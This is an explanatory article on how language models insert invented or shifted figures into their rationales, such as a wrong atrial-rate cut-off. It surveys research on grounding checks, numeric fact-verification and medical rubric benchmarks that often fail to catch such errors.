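# Detecting invented but plausible figures and facts in the rationales of language models

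## What an invented specific in a model's rationale is

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People who ask a model medical, legal or engineering questions often want reasons as well as an answer. A rationale is the text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer or for another model's decision, whether it writes that text before or after the answer. Rationales often contain specifics, which are concrete details that a reader could look up, such as a number with its unit, a threshold, a date, a named study or a clause of a guideline.

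An invented specific is a detail that a model states as fact but that neither its input nor any authoritative source supports. The authoritative source for a value is the applicable version of the document or record that sets or first reports it. For a drug's maximum dose, that is the current label, not an outdated label or a blog post that repeats the dose. For a trial's result, it is the trial's own publication.

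Researchers usually call such errors hallucinations, which Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define as fluent and grammatical text that is inaccurate or lacks external support. They note that errors from older language models were easier to catch because the false output was often nonsense. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026), in *ReFACT*, prefer "confabulation" for scientific text that is wrong but sounds right to a non-expert, such as the claim that mitochondria produce glucose through cellular respiration. They produced 1,001 such texts by changing a term or negating a statement in popular answers from a moderated science forum. In their preliminary tests, passages with the science inverted still scored above 0.85 on automatic measures of similarity in meaning. An invented specific is narrower than either term and may be a single number in an otherwise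 correct sentence.

### A heart rate and a cut-off

The following constructed case is based on an error that a real model made. A patient's pacemaker, which logs the rhythm of the atria (the upper chambers of the heart), records an episode with an atrial rate of 172 beats per minute. A doctor asks a language model whether this counts as an atrial high-rate episode. Cardiologists watch for these episodes because they can point to undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. The model answers no, writing in its rationale that 172 is below the cut-off of 175 beats per minute.

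Van Gelder, Rienstra and colleagues (2024), in *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation*, from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), define these episodes as generally lasting more than five minutes with an atrial rate of at least 170. The patient's 172 therefore meets the rate criterion, and the model concluded the opposite. The diagnosis also depends on duration, and someone has to inspect the tracing in case it is an electrical artefact. The patient and the exchange are fictitious, but the wrong cut-off has appeared in real model answers. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, report that a clinician found 175 in place of 170 in two answers, both of which an automated check had accepted.

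Everything else in the rationale is correct. The model copied the patient's rate correctly, the category exists and has a rate cut-off, 172 is less than 175, and the conclusion follows from the premises. A doctor who doesn't remember the cut-off has no reason to question the 175.

### Three errors that look alike on the page

If the model had set the cut-off at 163, and no guideline, trial or device manual used that number for anything relevant, the value would have no basis. A wrong figure can also be a shifted value, a real one that the model reproduces slightly wrong, and 175 beside 170 looks like one.

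A misattributed value is a real number attached to the wrong quantity, population, condition or source. *Atrial High-Rate Episodes and Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation* (Griffith Brookles, De Ponti and colleagues, 2024) lists the definitions used in sixteen studies, including the ASSERT trial, which followed 2,580 patients with implanted devices and counted episodes above 190 beats per minute. A model that gave 190 as the ESC's cut-off would be attributing a trial's number to a guideline. It could make the same kind of mistake with duration by giving 30 seconds, a familiar figure for atrial fibrillation on an electrocardiogram, as the ESC's duration for a high-rate episode in a pacemaker log.

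A reader cannot tell from the text which of these happened. The ESC itself used to give 175, and Griffith Brookles and colleagues still cited it as the ESC definition in their August 2024 review. The model may have changed 170 to 175. It may instead have reproduced the older edition's number and presented it as the current one, which would be misattribution. Or it may have generated a round number in the right range without drawing on any particular document. The practical course is to compare the stated value with the source that applies and call 175 a shifted value, using the term only to describe the gap between the two numbers, not how the model arrived at 175.

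A model can also make up a figure that happens to be correct. The sixteen studies used six different rate cut-offs, from 170 to 220, so a model that picked one of the six at random would write 170 about one time in six. A checker would then correctly find nothing wrong, since the guideline supports the figure and it is not an invented specific by the definition above. But a lucky guess gives no reason to trust the model's next figure.

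### Factuality, support by the input, and faithfulness

Whether a figure is correct, whether it was in the model's input, and whether it affected the answer are three separate questions.

A statement is factual if it agrees with the world, as "The ESC cut-off is 170" does. It is supported by the input if it agrees with the documents or data that the model received. "The atrial rate was 172" is supported because the number is in the pacemaker log. If the model received only that log, the sentence about 170 is true but unsupported. A rationale is faithful if it agrees with what actually produced the decision. Suppose a model correctly writes that 172 exceeds 170, but would have answered yes whatever the atrial rate was, because the doctor's question already called the event a high-rate episode. Its rationale is factual but unfaithful, and such rationales have their own research literature.

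Writers use these words differently, as Wang and colleagues remark. They define faithfulness as consistency with the source input, regardless of the facts. Alansari and Luqman define it as agreement with the input or context, and also include following the user's instructions and avoiding self-contradiction. A "faithfulness score" in a paper may well measure only support by the input and have no bearing on the model's actual reasons, so it helps to check the paper's definition first.

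Alansari and Luqman also distinguish intrinsic hallucination, where the output contradicts the source text, from extrinsic hallucination, where it adds something the source text can neither confirm nor refute. In their example of the extrinsic kind, a model asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may be accurate, but it isn't in the reference text. The wrong cut-off of 175 is also extrinsic relative to the pacemaker log. The log contains a heart rate but no cut-off, so nothing in it contradicts the model's claim.

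### Why models produce such values

Training explains much of why models invent specifics. In the main phase of training, a model processes a very large body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training procedure adjusts the model to lower its loss, the sum over all positions of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. The loss is calculated the same way whether a fragment is true or false, clinically important or trivial, so the digits of a cut-off get no more weight than the prepositions around them.

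Suppose the training text gives the cut-off as 175 five times as often as 170, in otherwise similar sentences. The loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 5/6 to 175 and 1/6 to 170, whichever edition of the guideline is in force. A model that had learned this text as well as possible would still write 175 in most of its answers.

The ratio is plausible. Of the sixteen studies that Griffith Brookles and colleagues tabulate, five used a threshold of 175 beats per minute for at least some devices and only one used 170. *Clinical- and Device-Related Factors Associated With Atrial High Rate Episodes*, a paper on pacemaker patients, describes at least 175 beats per minute for five to six minutes as "the most accepted threshold". The proportions in a training corpus may differ from those in sixteen studies, and naming the 2024 edition in the question may improve the odds if the model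 saw that edition in training. But the arithmetic shows how a model can get a value wrong without malfunctioning. Alansari and Luqman give the same cause in general terms, saying that language models are probabilistic and so put coherence and fluency ahead of correctness.

This problem affects exact values more than general statements. Many exact values appear in only a handful of documents, so a model sees many examples of the sentence's form (a rate of at least some round number, for at least some number of minutes) but few of the digits. Exact values also go out of date. The ESC revises its guidelines every few years, while a model's training text stops at some date and may contain far more writing based on the old edition than on the new one. Masimov and colleagues suspect that the errors they saw were drift rather than outright invention, with the model reproducing an older edition's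 value, a neighbouring threshold or the figure for a neighbouring class of patients. They infer this from the pattern of errors in one medical specialty and did not examine the model's internals.

### Why a citation is easier to check than a cut-off

The largest counts of invented specifics are of citations to papers that do not exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the research repositories arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They looked up each cited title in an index built from two catalogues of scholarly literature, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references at the first attempt. They then removed entries that were not academic references from the rest, repaired titles that their software had extracted badly, and searched Google Scholar for what remained.

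Some references failed to match even before language models came into use, because of formatting errors and gaps in the catalogues. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the failures above that earlier rate. By August 2025 these made up 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections received 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

In experiments between 2023 and 2025, researchers asked models directly for references and found far higher rates of invention, from 19.9% to 91.4%. Part of the gap must come from authors checking what the model gives them, and part from the many references that no model supplied. The invented references that get through are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched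 rose by 0.1 points. When an invented reference names a real scientist, that scientist has on average 68.8% more publications than scientists named in comparable genuine citations, which is roughly what one would expect from a system that favours probable text.

The audit estimates how common invented references are across a population, but it does not establish that a model made up any particular unmatched reference. It also checks only titles, so a real paper cited for a figure it does not contain would pass. The method works because a paper either exists or does not, and the catalogues list nearly all that exist. People still miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references get past arXiv's moderators, whose job does not include auditing reference lists, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version.

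Most thresholds and parameters have no such catalogue, and finding that a number exists would not show that it is right. A search for 175, for example, turns up real studies that used it and a real review that attributes it to the ESC. To catch the error, a checker has to know which quantity is at issue, for which patients and devices, and in which edition of which document. The comparison sign can matter too, since a patient at exactly 170 meets a criterion of "at least 170" but fails one of "above 170". Zhao and colleagues argue that science is about the best case for catching invented details, because it has indexes and layers of editors, and that less orderly fields probably contain more of them. They did not measure those fields, but their reasoning seems sound for a cut-off in the middle of a sentence.

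Few organisations can afford to have an expert check every rationale against the guideline, so developers often use software instead. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. A rubric is a list of criteria, fixed before anyone sees the answer, that a judge or a person uses to score it. A verifier is a model or program that compares a claim with evidence and labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. For example, it should label the claim that the cut-off is 175 unverifiable if its only evidence is the pacemaker log, but refuted if it has the right page of the 2024 guideline.

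## What grounding checks compare, and which figures they miss

A grounding check tests whether the context a model received, meaning its documents or data, entails a claim in the model's output. In logic, a context entails a claim if the claim is true in every situation in which the context is true. Software applies a looser standard, roughly whether a careful reader of the context would accept the claim. The context can also contradict the claim or leave it open. Many tools return only "supported" or "unsupported", so contradicted and open claims get the same label.

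For the pacemaker patient, C is the device log. It entails "the atrial rate was 172 beats per minute" and contradicts "the atrial rate was 127", but it neither entails nor contradicts the correct cut-off of 170 or the wrong one of 175. The definition also covers a rationale about another program's decision, where C is usually a table of that program's inputs and their weights.

Most tests of these checks use cases where C contains the right value and the claim alters it, such as a miscopied heart rate. Catching these errors is much easier than catching a cut-off that C never mentions.

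### How each kind of check treats a changed digit

The simplest check extracts the numbers from a claim and searches for them in C. If the model writes a heart rate of 127 where the log has 172, the search fails and the check flags the claim, however plausible 127 looks. But the check passes a wrong number that happens to occur elsewhere in C, so a false claim that an episode lasted 172 seconds could pass because 172 appears as the heart rate. It also flags correct figures that the model has converted to another form. For example, if C gives a rate of 170 beats per minute, the check can flag the equivalent figure of one beat every 353 milliseconds.

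Developers add tolerance to avoid such false alarms. A fuzzy match accepts strings that are mostly alike, which is risky with numbers. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, give the example of an invoice total of €1,234.56 that a model extracts as €1,243.56. One common measure of similarity doubles the number of characters that two strings share in the same order and divides by their combined length. The two totals share seven of their eight characters, so they are 87.5% alike, and a fuzzy match with an 85% threshold would accept the wrong total. It still fails in their worked example because the program also looks for an exact match and for the value beside a label such as "Total Due:".

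Embedding similarity is good for finding a relevant passage but poor for judging a number in it, because it ignores digits almost entirely. A program converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. It then computes the cosine of the angle between vectors u and v, which is u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) and is close to 1 for texts about the same thing. Changing 170 to 175 doesn't change the subject of the sentence, so the score barely moves. Whole statements have the same problem, since Wang and colleagues found high scores for passages with the science inverted.

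An entailment model is a language model, often a small one, trained on pairs of texts to estimate whether one supports the other. An LLM judge does the same job from written instructions. Both can use the sentence around a number to interpret it, so they may correctly accept 353 milliseconds between beats when the source gives 170 beats per minute, but they may also wrongly accept 175 beats per minute.

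Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, compared matching programs, entailment models and large language models on 1,500 pairs, each an evidence sentence and its summary. Each summary was either correct or had one of four errors: a unit of the wrong kind, a value off by a factor of ten or more, a wrong relation (which includes smaller changes in value, such as 24 hours to 48), or an added claim. Language models wrote and labelled the pairs, and a human spot check of 50 labels found 94% correct. Zhang scored each system by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of a system's flags that are right) with recall (the share of actual cases it flags).

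A rule-based program that extracts quantities and converts their units scored 0.708 on errors of a factor of ten, but 0 on relations, the class that would include writing 175 instead of 170. Ready-made entailment models did worse overall. Averaged over the five classes, MiniCheck scored 0.295 and FactCG 0.184. This average penalizes them because a model that returns only "supported" or "unsupported" cannot identify the type of error. Their scores on the correct summaries are a fairer comparison. There, a baseline that calls everything correct scores 0.363 and MiniCheck scored 0.714. VeriFastScore had the same scores as the baseline, and Granite Guardian scored 0, meaning it accepted essentially none of the correct summaries.

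Large recent models did far better, with GPT-5.5 averaging 0.951 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaging 0.973. A small model that Zhang trained on the task reached 0.899, but it accepted only 36.5% of correct summaries after Zhang restated their quantities in equivalent terms, such as 95 °C as 368.15 K. Adding such restatements to the training data raised the acceptance rate to 98.2%.

Răduță and colleagues tested matching on RAGTruth, a public collection of model responses in which human annotators marked every passage that conflicts with the source or has no basis in it. They work for FlowX.AI, a vendor whose product uses this kind of check, and they tested a simplified version of the product's check. It combined exact matching, fuzzy matching and arithmetic, such as testing whether the lines of an invoice add up to its total. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a check gives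 a randomly chosen faulty response a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

On 2,700 responses the program scored 0.640, barely above the 0.627 for exact matching alone. An LLM judge scored 0.846 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.843 with GPT-5.4-mini, and averaging the matcher's score with the judge's slightly lowered both results. Matching did best on text a model wrote from a structured record (0.667) and was not far above chance on question answering (0.569) and summaries (0.575). At the team's chosen threshold, the matcher caught 84.2% of faulty responses, but 58.5% of the responses it flagged were sound. RAGTruth includes every kind of unsupported statement, so some errors involve no number that a matcher could catch. Still, I trust the finding that a plain judge beats the vendor's method, because a vendor has little reason to understate its own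 results.

### Altered numbers when the evidence holds the right one

A sharper test changes only the number in a claim that the evidence supports, then checks whether the verdict changes. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) did this with real claims from fact-checking organisations, each paired with its evidence. Four of its edits put a different value into a true claim. One raised the number by 10% and wrote it in words, another gave a wrong round number after "about", a third gave a range that excluded the right value, and the fourth substituted random digits. Other edits replaced the digits with # signs or put a minus sign in front of percentages.

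All eleven model set-ups run with instructions alone caught random digits more often than the 10% change. GPT-4o rejected 90.6% of claims with random digits and 73.2% of those with the 10% change. For GPT-5 the rates were closer, at 89.2% and 86.4%. Part of the difference may come from the switch from digits to words, but the size of the error seems to matter too. One model treated the difference between a claim of $330,000 and evidence of $300,000 as minor. Writing 175 for 170 is an even smaller error, at under 3%.

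Aarnes and Setty made the models stricter by showing them examples of altered claims. The $30,000 then counted as a significant mismatch, and the share of 10% changes that Qwen3-32B caught rose from 58.8% to 73.7%. But the model also rejected more true claims. When a claim replaced an exact value with a range that contained it, Qwen3-32B's acceptance rate fell from 62.2% to 44.4%.

The same researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026). GPT-5.4 Pro caught 74.0% of altered claims and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 73.9%. Hidden digits and minus signs lowered these averages, and GPT-5.4 Pro caught only 17.0% of the claims with hidden digits. On the four edits that insert a different value, both models caught about 90%. That figure overstates how well GPT-5.4 Pro detects altered values, because it also rejected 21.9% of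 the unaltered true claims, and a model that leans towards answering "false" will do well on claims that an edit has made false.

Training on ordinary examples made the problem much worse. A version of Qwen3-8B that Aarnes and Setty trained only on unaltered claims judged 95.8% of the true ones correctly but caught only 8.7% of the altered ones. It had apparently learned to go by the wording and ignore the numbers. Adding altered claims to the training raised the catch rate to 97.7%. The improvement carried over unevenly to new kinds of edit, and a model trained on every edit except the switch from digits to words caught 62.0% of claims with that edit.

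### When the context has no such number

In all these experiments, the evidence either confirmed or refuted the claim. The pacemaker log does neither for the cut-off, so the verdict depends on how the check treats such claims.

A strict check accepts only what C states or what follows from it. It flags 175, but it would also flag 170, the statement that high-rate episodes can point to atrial fibrillation, and any other medical knowledge the model adds. A doctor who saw a warning beside every such sentence would not know which one to look up and would probably start ignoring the warnings.

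A lenient check also accepts what a competent person could reasonably add to C. It accepts the statement about atrial fibrillation and the cut-off of 170. It would probably accept 175 too, because cardiologists wrote that number for years. An LLM judge might reject 175 if it learned in training that 170 is the current value. But it would then rely on its own memory, which comes from the same sort of text that led the first model to write 175.

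However strict or lenient it is, a check that uses only the log cannot reliably pass 170 and flag 175, because nothing in the log shows which cut-off is right. Adding the guideline to C would separate them, but then someone has to find the right passage in the right edition.

Strict flags still carry some information. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks with real clinical text. After removing every word that also appeared in the input, they found that numbers, units and measurement terms were disproportionately more common in reasoning that led to wrong answers than in reasoning that led to right ones. Accuracy was also higher when the reasoning kept to medical concepts from the input. Figures from outside the input are thus associated with a higher risk of error, although tasks that involve numbers may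 simply be harder. The association is too coarse to identify a particular wrong cut-off.

### Invented amounts in financial summaries

A strict rule suits some tasks, such as summarization. A summary should add nothing to its source, so any amount that isn't in the source is an error, even if it is true. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, applied such a rule to summaries of financial text and sorted the invented figures into three levels by how hard they are to detect.

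The most obvious level covers amounts with a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a pattern search can find. Bare quantities such as "3.3 billion" are harder because a program has to extract them and look for them in the source. The hardest level covers claims that imply a quantity without stating one, such as "revenue increased". For these, Li and Liu's detector looks for stock phrases about trends and then searches the source for the key word. Li and Liu also put unsupported percentages at this level.

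The experiment used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model, and further-trained versions of it. One version was trained on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing tasks. Another was trained on these plus 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 calculation exercises. All the models then summarised 240 passages, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from companies' annual filings. Half of the passages contained no absolute amounts.

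| Share of summaries flagged | Currency amounts | Bare quantities | Implied quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on financial writing | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Trained on writing, questions and calculation | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

Li and Liu's abstract gives 98% in place of 90.8%, but their own counts (218 of 240 summaries) support the lower figure.

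One passage gave the growth in Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 142%, but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. Both trained models wrote that the company had revenue of USD 1.3 billion, with growth of 13% in one summary and 11% in the other. Many of the invented figures were stock phrases. "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the summaries from the model with calculation training, whatever the passage was about. A reader would see nothing odd in that amount in one summary but would notice the repetition after comparing twenty.

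Better arithmetic did not help. Training on calculation alone raised the share of sums that the model got right to within 1% from 0 to 32%, but the version trained on calculation and the other material combined invented more amounts than the one trained on writing. To check whether more training alone explained this, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 writing examples. Its rate of invented currency amounts was lower, at 64.6%, but it often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left fewer chances to invent anything.

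Li and Liu attribute the original model's 17.9% mainly to errors by their detector, which counted faithful paraphrases of the source, such as a statement that margins "remained stable", as inventions. After checking a sample of the flagged cases by hand, they put the true rate near zero. The detector also flagged 35.0% of the original model's summaries of real filings that contained currency amounts, because the model had copied genuine amounts in a form that matched the search pattern.

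The detector also missed many invented amounts. Two annotators labelled a sample of the summaries, and Li and Liu compared the detector's output with the labels on which both agreed. It had missed 1.1% of the invented currency amounts, 46.6% of the bare quantities and 45.7% of the implied ones. Of the 34 missed bare quantities, 32 were in summaries of passages without amounts, where the published rate for both trained models is 0%. Some of these misses may be a matter of definition, since the annotators disagreed over whether "3.3 billion" counts separately when it appears inside "USD 3.3 billion". The published rates for bare quantities are best read as minimums. The results for one small model are also weak evidence of how often large current models invent amounts.

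### Clinical notes: accepting inferences but not doses

Clinical notes need more leeway than financial summaries. A SOAP note records what the patient reports (subjective), what the examination finds (objective), the doctor's assessment and the plan. The writer is supposed to translate everyday words into medical ones and may name a diagnosis that nobody said aloud.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, generated notes from 100 anonymised consultations and used an LLM judge to check the claims against the transcripts. Under strict instructions to flag anything that nobody had directly stated, the judge reported a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. It flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "emesis" because the transcript had "vomiting".

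The researchers then told the judge to accept synonyms, standard summary phrases and medically reasonable inferences, and gave it access to databases of medical terms. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. The judge still had to flag any specific medication, dose, frequency or duration with no equivalent in the transcript, any test or procedure that nobody mentioned, and anything that contradicted a stated fact.

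The judge and the annotators could have similar averages without flagging the same claims. Vachhani and colleagues list individual verdicts for one consultation, and its printed transcript and note suggest that the limits are hard to enforce. The patient says that he smoked for about fifteen years but never says how much. The note records a "15 pack-year history", which is right only if he averaged a pack a day, since a pack-year is one pack a day for a year. This is a misattributed value, but a number search would pass it because the transcript contains the fifteen.

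The note also plans to reassess the patient in "4-8 weeks", but the doctor said four. The rule on durations seems to cover this, yet the researchers list only two claims as hallucinated, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, and neither is in the printed note.

The rule on doses and durations also suits notes better than rationales. A dose in a note should come from the consultation, so its absence from the transcript is good evidence that the model invented it. A cut-off in a rationale comes from a guideline, so even a correct one wouldn't be expected in the patient's record. If developers extended the rule to cut-offs, the judge would flag the wrong cut-off, 175, but it would also flag the right one, 170, in every correct rationale.

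## Why rubric scores often do not change when a figure is wrong

A grounding check can't verify a cut-off when the model's input doesn't contain one to compare it with. A rubric can supply that value if its author writes a criterion such as "gives the cut-off as at least 170 beats per minute". In medicine, where the most direct evidence comes from, rubric authors seldom write such criteria, and most wrong figures don't change the score.

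### From criteria to a score

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric asks for one overall verdict. An analytic rubric scores several qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of about 5,000 medical conversations, uses the atomic kind. Physicians wrote its criteria and gave each one up to 10 points, or as few as −10 for things an answer should not do. A grader, which is an LLM judge working from the rubric, takes one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. The score is

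S = (sum of wₖsₖ over all criteria) / (sum of the positive wₖ),

where wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a pacemaker patient has an atrial rate of 190, so that the correct cut-off of 170 and the wrong one of 175 lead to the same conclusion. A constructed rubric for the doctor's question might have four criteria:

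- 6 points: says that the rate meets the criterion for a high-rate episode
- 5 points: explains that such episodes can point to undiagnosed atrial fibrillation
- 5 points: advises someone to inspect the tracing for artefacts
- −8 points: recommends blood-thinning drugs on the strength of the log alone

A rationale that meets the first two criteria, omits the tracing and recommends no drugs scores 11/16 (0.69), whether it gives the cut-off as 170 or 175. Adding a fifth criterion worth 4 points, "gives the cut-off as at least 170 beats per minute", would separate the two versions. The correct version, with 170, would score 15/20 (0.75), and the version with 175 would score 11/20 (0.55).

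If the fifth criterion instead read "contains no incorrect medical statements", the grader would again have to rely on its own memory, and it might give the 4 points to the rationale with the wrong cut-off. For the original patient, at 172 beats per minute, the first criterion would have exposed the error indirectly, because the wrong cut-off led the model to the wrong conclusion. If a wrong figure does not change the conclusion, the other criteria will not expose it in this way.

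### The same errors under three rubrics

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026) tested how often medical errors change rubric scores. The study used pairs of answers to the same question, one sound and one faulty, and scored each answer separately. Its measure, paired AUROC, gives a pair 1 if the sound answer scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 if the faulty answer scores higher, and then averages over all pairs. If the sound answer scores higher in three pairs out of ten, six pairs tie and the faulty answer scores higher in one, the paired AUROC is (3 + 6 × ½) / 10 = 0.6. A rubric that ties every pair gets 0.5, and so does a rubric that picks winners at random, so the share of ties is needed to tell them apart.

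The first experiment used MedHallu, a public collection of medical questions, each with a correct answer taken from a research abstract and a false answer written by a language model. Many of the correct answers mention "our findings" or a study the reader can't see, which would reveal that they are correct, so Farrow and colleagues kept only the 490 pairs whose correct answers make sense on their own. Each false answer also has a rating of easy, medium or hard, based on how many of three strong models failed to spot it.

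The team scored these pairs with three rubrics. They wrote the generic rubric by hand, with 12 criteria that suit any medical question, such as medical accuracy and completeness. OpenRubrics is a model that generates about eight criteria per question, designed to express general principles. RubricHub uses several models together to generate about 29 criteria per question, most of which mention particular facts. Three models of increasing ability did the grading. The table gives the paired AUROC for all pairs, with the values for the hard pairs in brackets.

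| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.583 (0.397) | 0.649 (0.500) | 0.794 (0.641) |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 (0.513) | 0.658 (0.582) | 0.669 (0.580) |
| RubricHub | 0.785 (0.736) | 0.817 (0.767) | 0.826 (0.792) |

With the generic rubric, results depended almost entirely on the grader. Qwen3-14B did worse than chance on the hard pairs, scoring the false answer higher in 46.7% and the correct answer higher in only 26.2%. The three graders' results were close with RubricHub's criteria, because a grader that can read the fact in the criterion needs less medical knowledge. GPT-4.1 did better with the 12 generic criteria than with OpenRubrics, probably because the generic rubric explicitly covers accuracy, which a strong grader can often judge.

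To find out which criteria distinguished correct answers from false ones, the researchers had a language model sort the 5,633 RubricHub criteria for the hard questions. It labelled 79% of them as fact-checking, meaning that a reader could settle them by looking something up. When the researchers removed these criteria, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The correct and the false answer often got the same score on the remaining criteria, which concerned style, structure and coverage.

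RubricHub had an unusual advantage in this test because the models that wrote its criteria had seen the rest of the abstract from which the correct answer came. A small entailment model that only compared each answer with that text did nearly as well as the rubric. The experiment therefore shows that naming the right fact in the criteria helps when the rubric's writer could hardly miss that fact.

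### Planting one error at a time

For working benchmarks, Farrow and colleagues planted the errors themselves in answers written by OpenAI's o3 model. This method, called error injection, changes only one thing in an answer, so a difference in score can be traced to that change. The team drew up 13 types of error from the medical literature and revised the list with clinicians.

Two of the types concern figures directly. A threshold error keeps the right action but changes the number at which to take it, for example by giving a blood-pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. A dosage error keeps the right medicine but changes the amount, frequency, timing or schedule. A third type, evidence fabrication, adds a fictional study, statistic or guideline. The other ten include wrong diagnoses, unsuitable treatments and advice to wait when a patient needs urgent care.

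Two models first judged independently whether an error type suited an answer. A dosage error, for example, is possible only if the answer mentions a medicine. If both models agreed that the error type was suitable, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the altered version without reference to the benchmark's criteria. A program then checked that the edit was small. For thresholds and doses, it allowed at most six tokens (words or fragments of words) to be removed and six to be added. An LLM judge then checked that the intended error was present, that it could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment, and that the text still read fluently. If an altered answer failed either check, the team allowed one more attempt before discarding it.

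Twelve reviewers with clinical training, including five doctors and a pharmacist, then looked at 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers of a pair agreed 69.2% of the time. In all 36 ratings of threshold and dosage errors, the reviewers said that the error could matter. The sample is small, with only nine pairs of each type, but the result makes these errors hard to dismiss as trivial.

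Reviewers disagreed about fabricated evidence, judging in half of their ratings that it could change management. One altered answer about hair transplants supported a correct graft-survival figure with an invented registry analysis of more than 15,000 cases. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, because the answer already set out the risks and benefits. A doctor thought the patient might be more likely to consent because of the invented analysis.

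### Scores before and after the error

The team ran the procedure on 500 HealthBench questions and on two other benchmarks. HealthBench Professional consists of 525 tasks that physicians wrote for clinical work, and LiveMedBench draws on medical cases posted online. The table shows how often each version scored higher.

| Benchmark and error | Pairs | Original higher | Tie | Altered higher | Paired AUROC |
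|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, all errors | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| Threshold | 228 | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 0.518 |
| Dosage | 146 | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 0.541 |
| LiveMedBench, all errors | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| Threshold | 295 | 11.5% | 80.3% | 8.2% | 0.517 |
| Dosage | 247 | 8.9% | 84.6% | 6.5% | 0.512 |
| HealthBench Professional, all errors | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |
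| Threshold | 208 | 5.8% | 90.9% | 3.4% | 0.512 |
| Dosage | 193 | 3.6% | 92.7% | 3.6% | 0.500 |

On all three benchmarks, the results for threshold and dosage errors are statistically indistinguishable from chance. HealthBench Professional has the most ties and the shortest rubrics, with about two criteria per question compared with about eleven for HealthBench.

The choice of grader could explain part of this. GPT-4.1, which graded HealthBench and LiveMedBench to match the benchmarks' usual set-up, is an older model. Farrow and colleagues therefore had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plant new errors in the HealthBench answers, and scored the 2,039 resulting pairs with three graders. For dosage errors, the AUROC was 0.555 with GPT-4.1, 0.578 with GLM 5.2 and 0.630 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a more capable grader did detect more wrong doses. For threshold errors, the AUROC with GPT-4.1 was just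 above chance at 0.549, and changing the grader made no useful difference (0.537 with GLM 5.2 and 0.539 with Gemini 3.1 Pro).

### Criteria that don't mention the figure

Whether the rubric has a criterion about the content changed by the planted error explains most of these results. The researchers had three language models decide, by majority vote, whether each question-specific HealthBench criterion concerned that content. The table shows the share of altered answers with no such criterion and the paired AUROC for each error type except failure to ask for missing information, which produced only six HealthBench pairs.

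| Planted error | Paired AUROC on HealthBench | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to wait when care is urgent | 0.846 | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 0.774 | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 0.761 | 47% |
| Urgent care advised without need | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omitted step or safeguard | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralised finding | 0.552 | 64% |
| Wrong dose | 0.541 | 72% |
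| Overconfidence | 0.541 | 79% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 0.524 | 80% |
| Wrong threshold | 0.518 | 88% |
| Fabricated evidence | 0.516 | 95% |

A physician who writes a rubric for a question about chest pain will probably include a criterion for mentioning emergency care, but can't foresee every number that a model might give. A model may quote a blood-pressure target, a kidney-function limit and a retest interval that nobody asked about, and the rubric would need a separate criterion, with the right value, for each of them. Covering fabricated evidence this way is close to impossible, because nobody can list in advance the studies that a model might make up.

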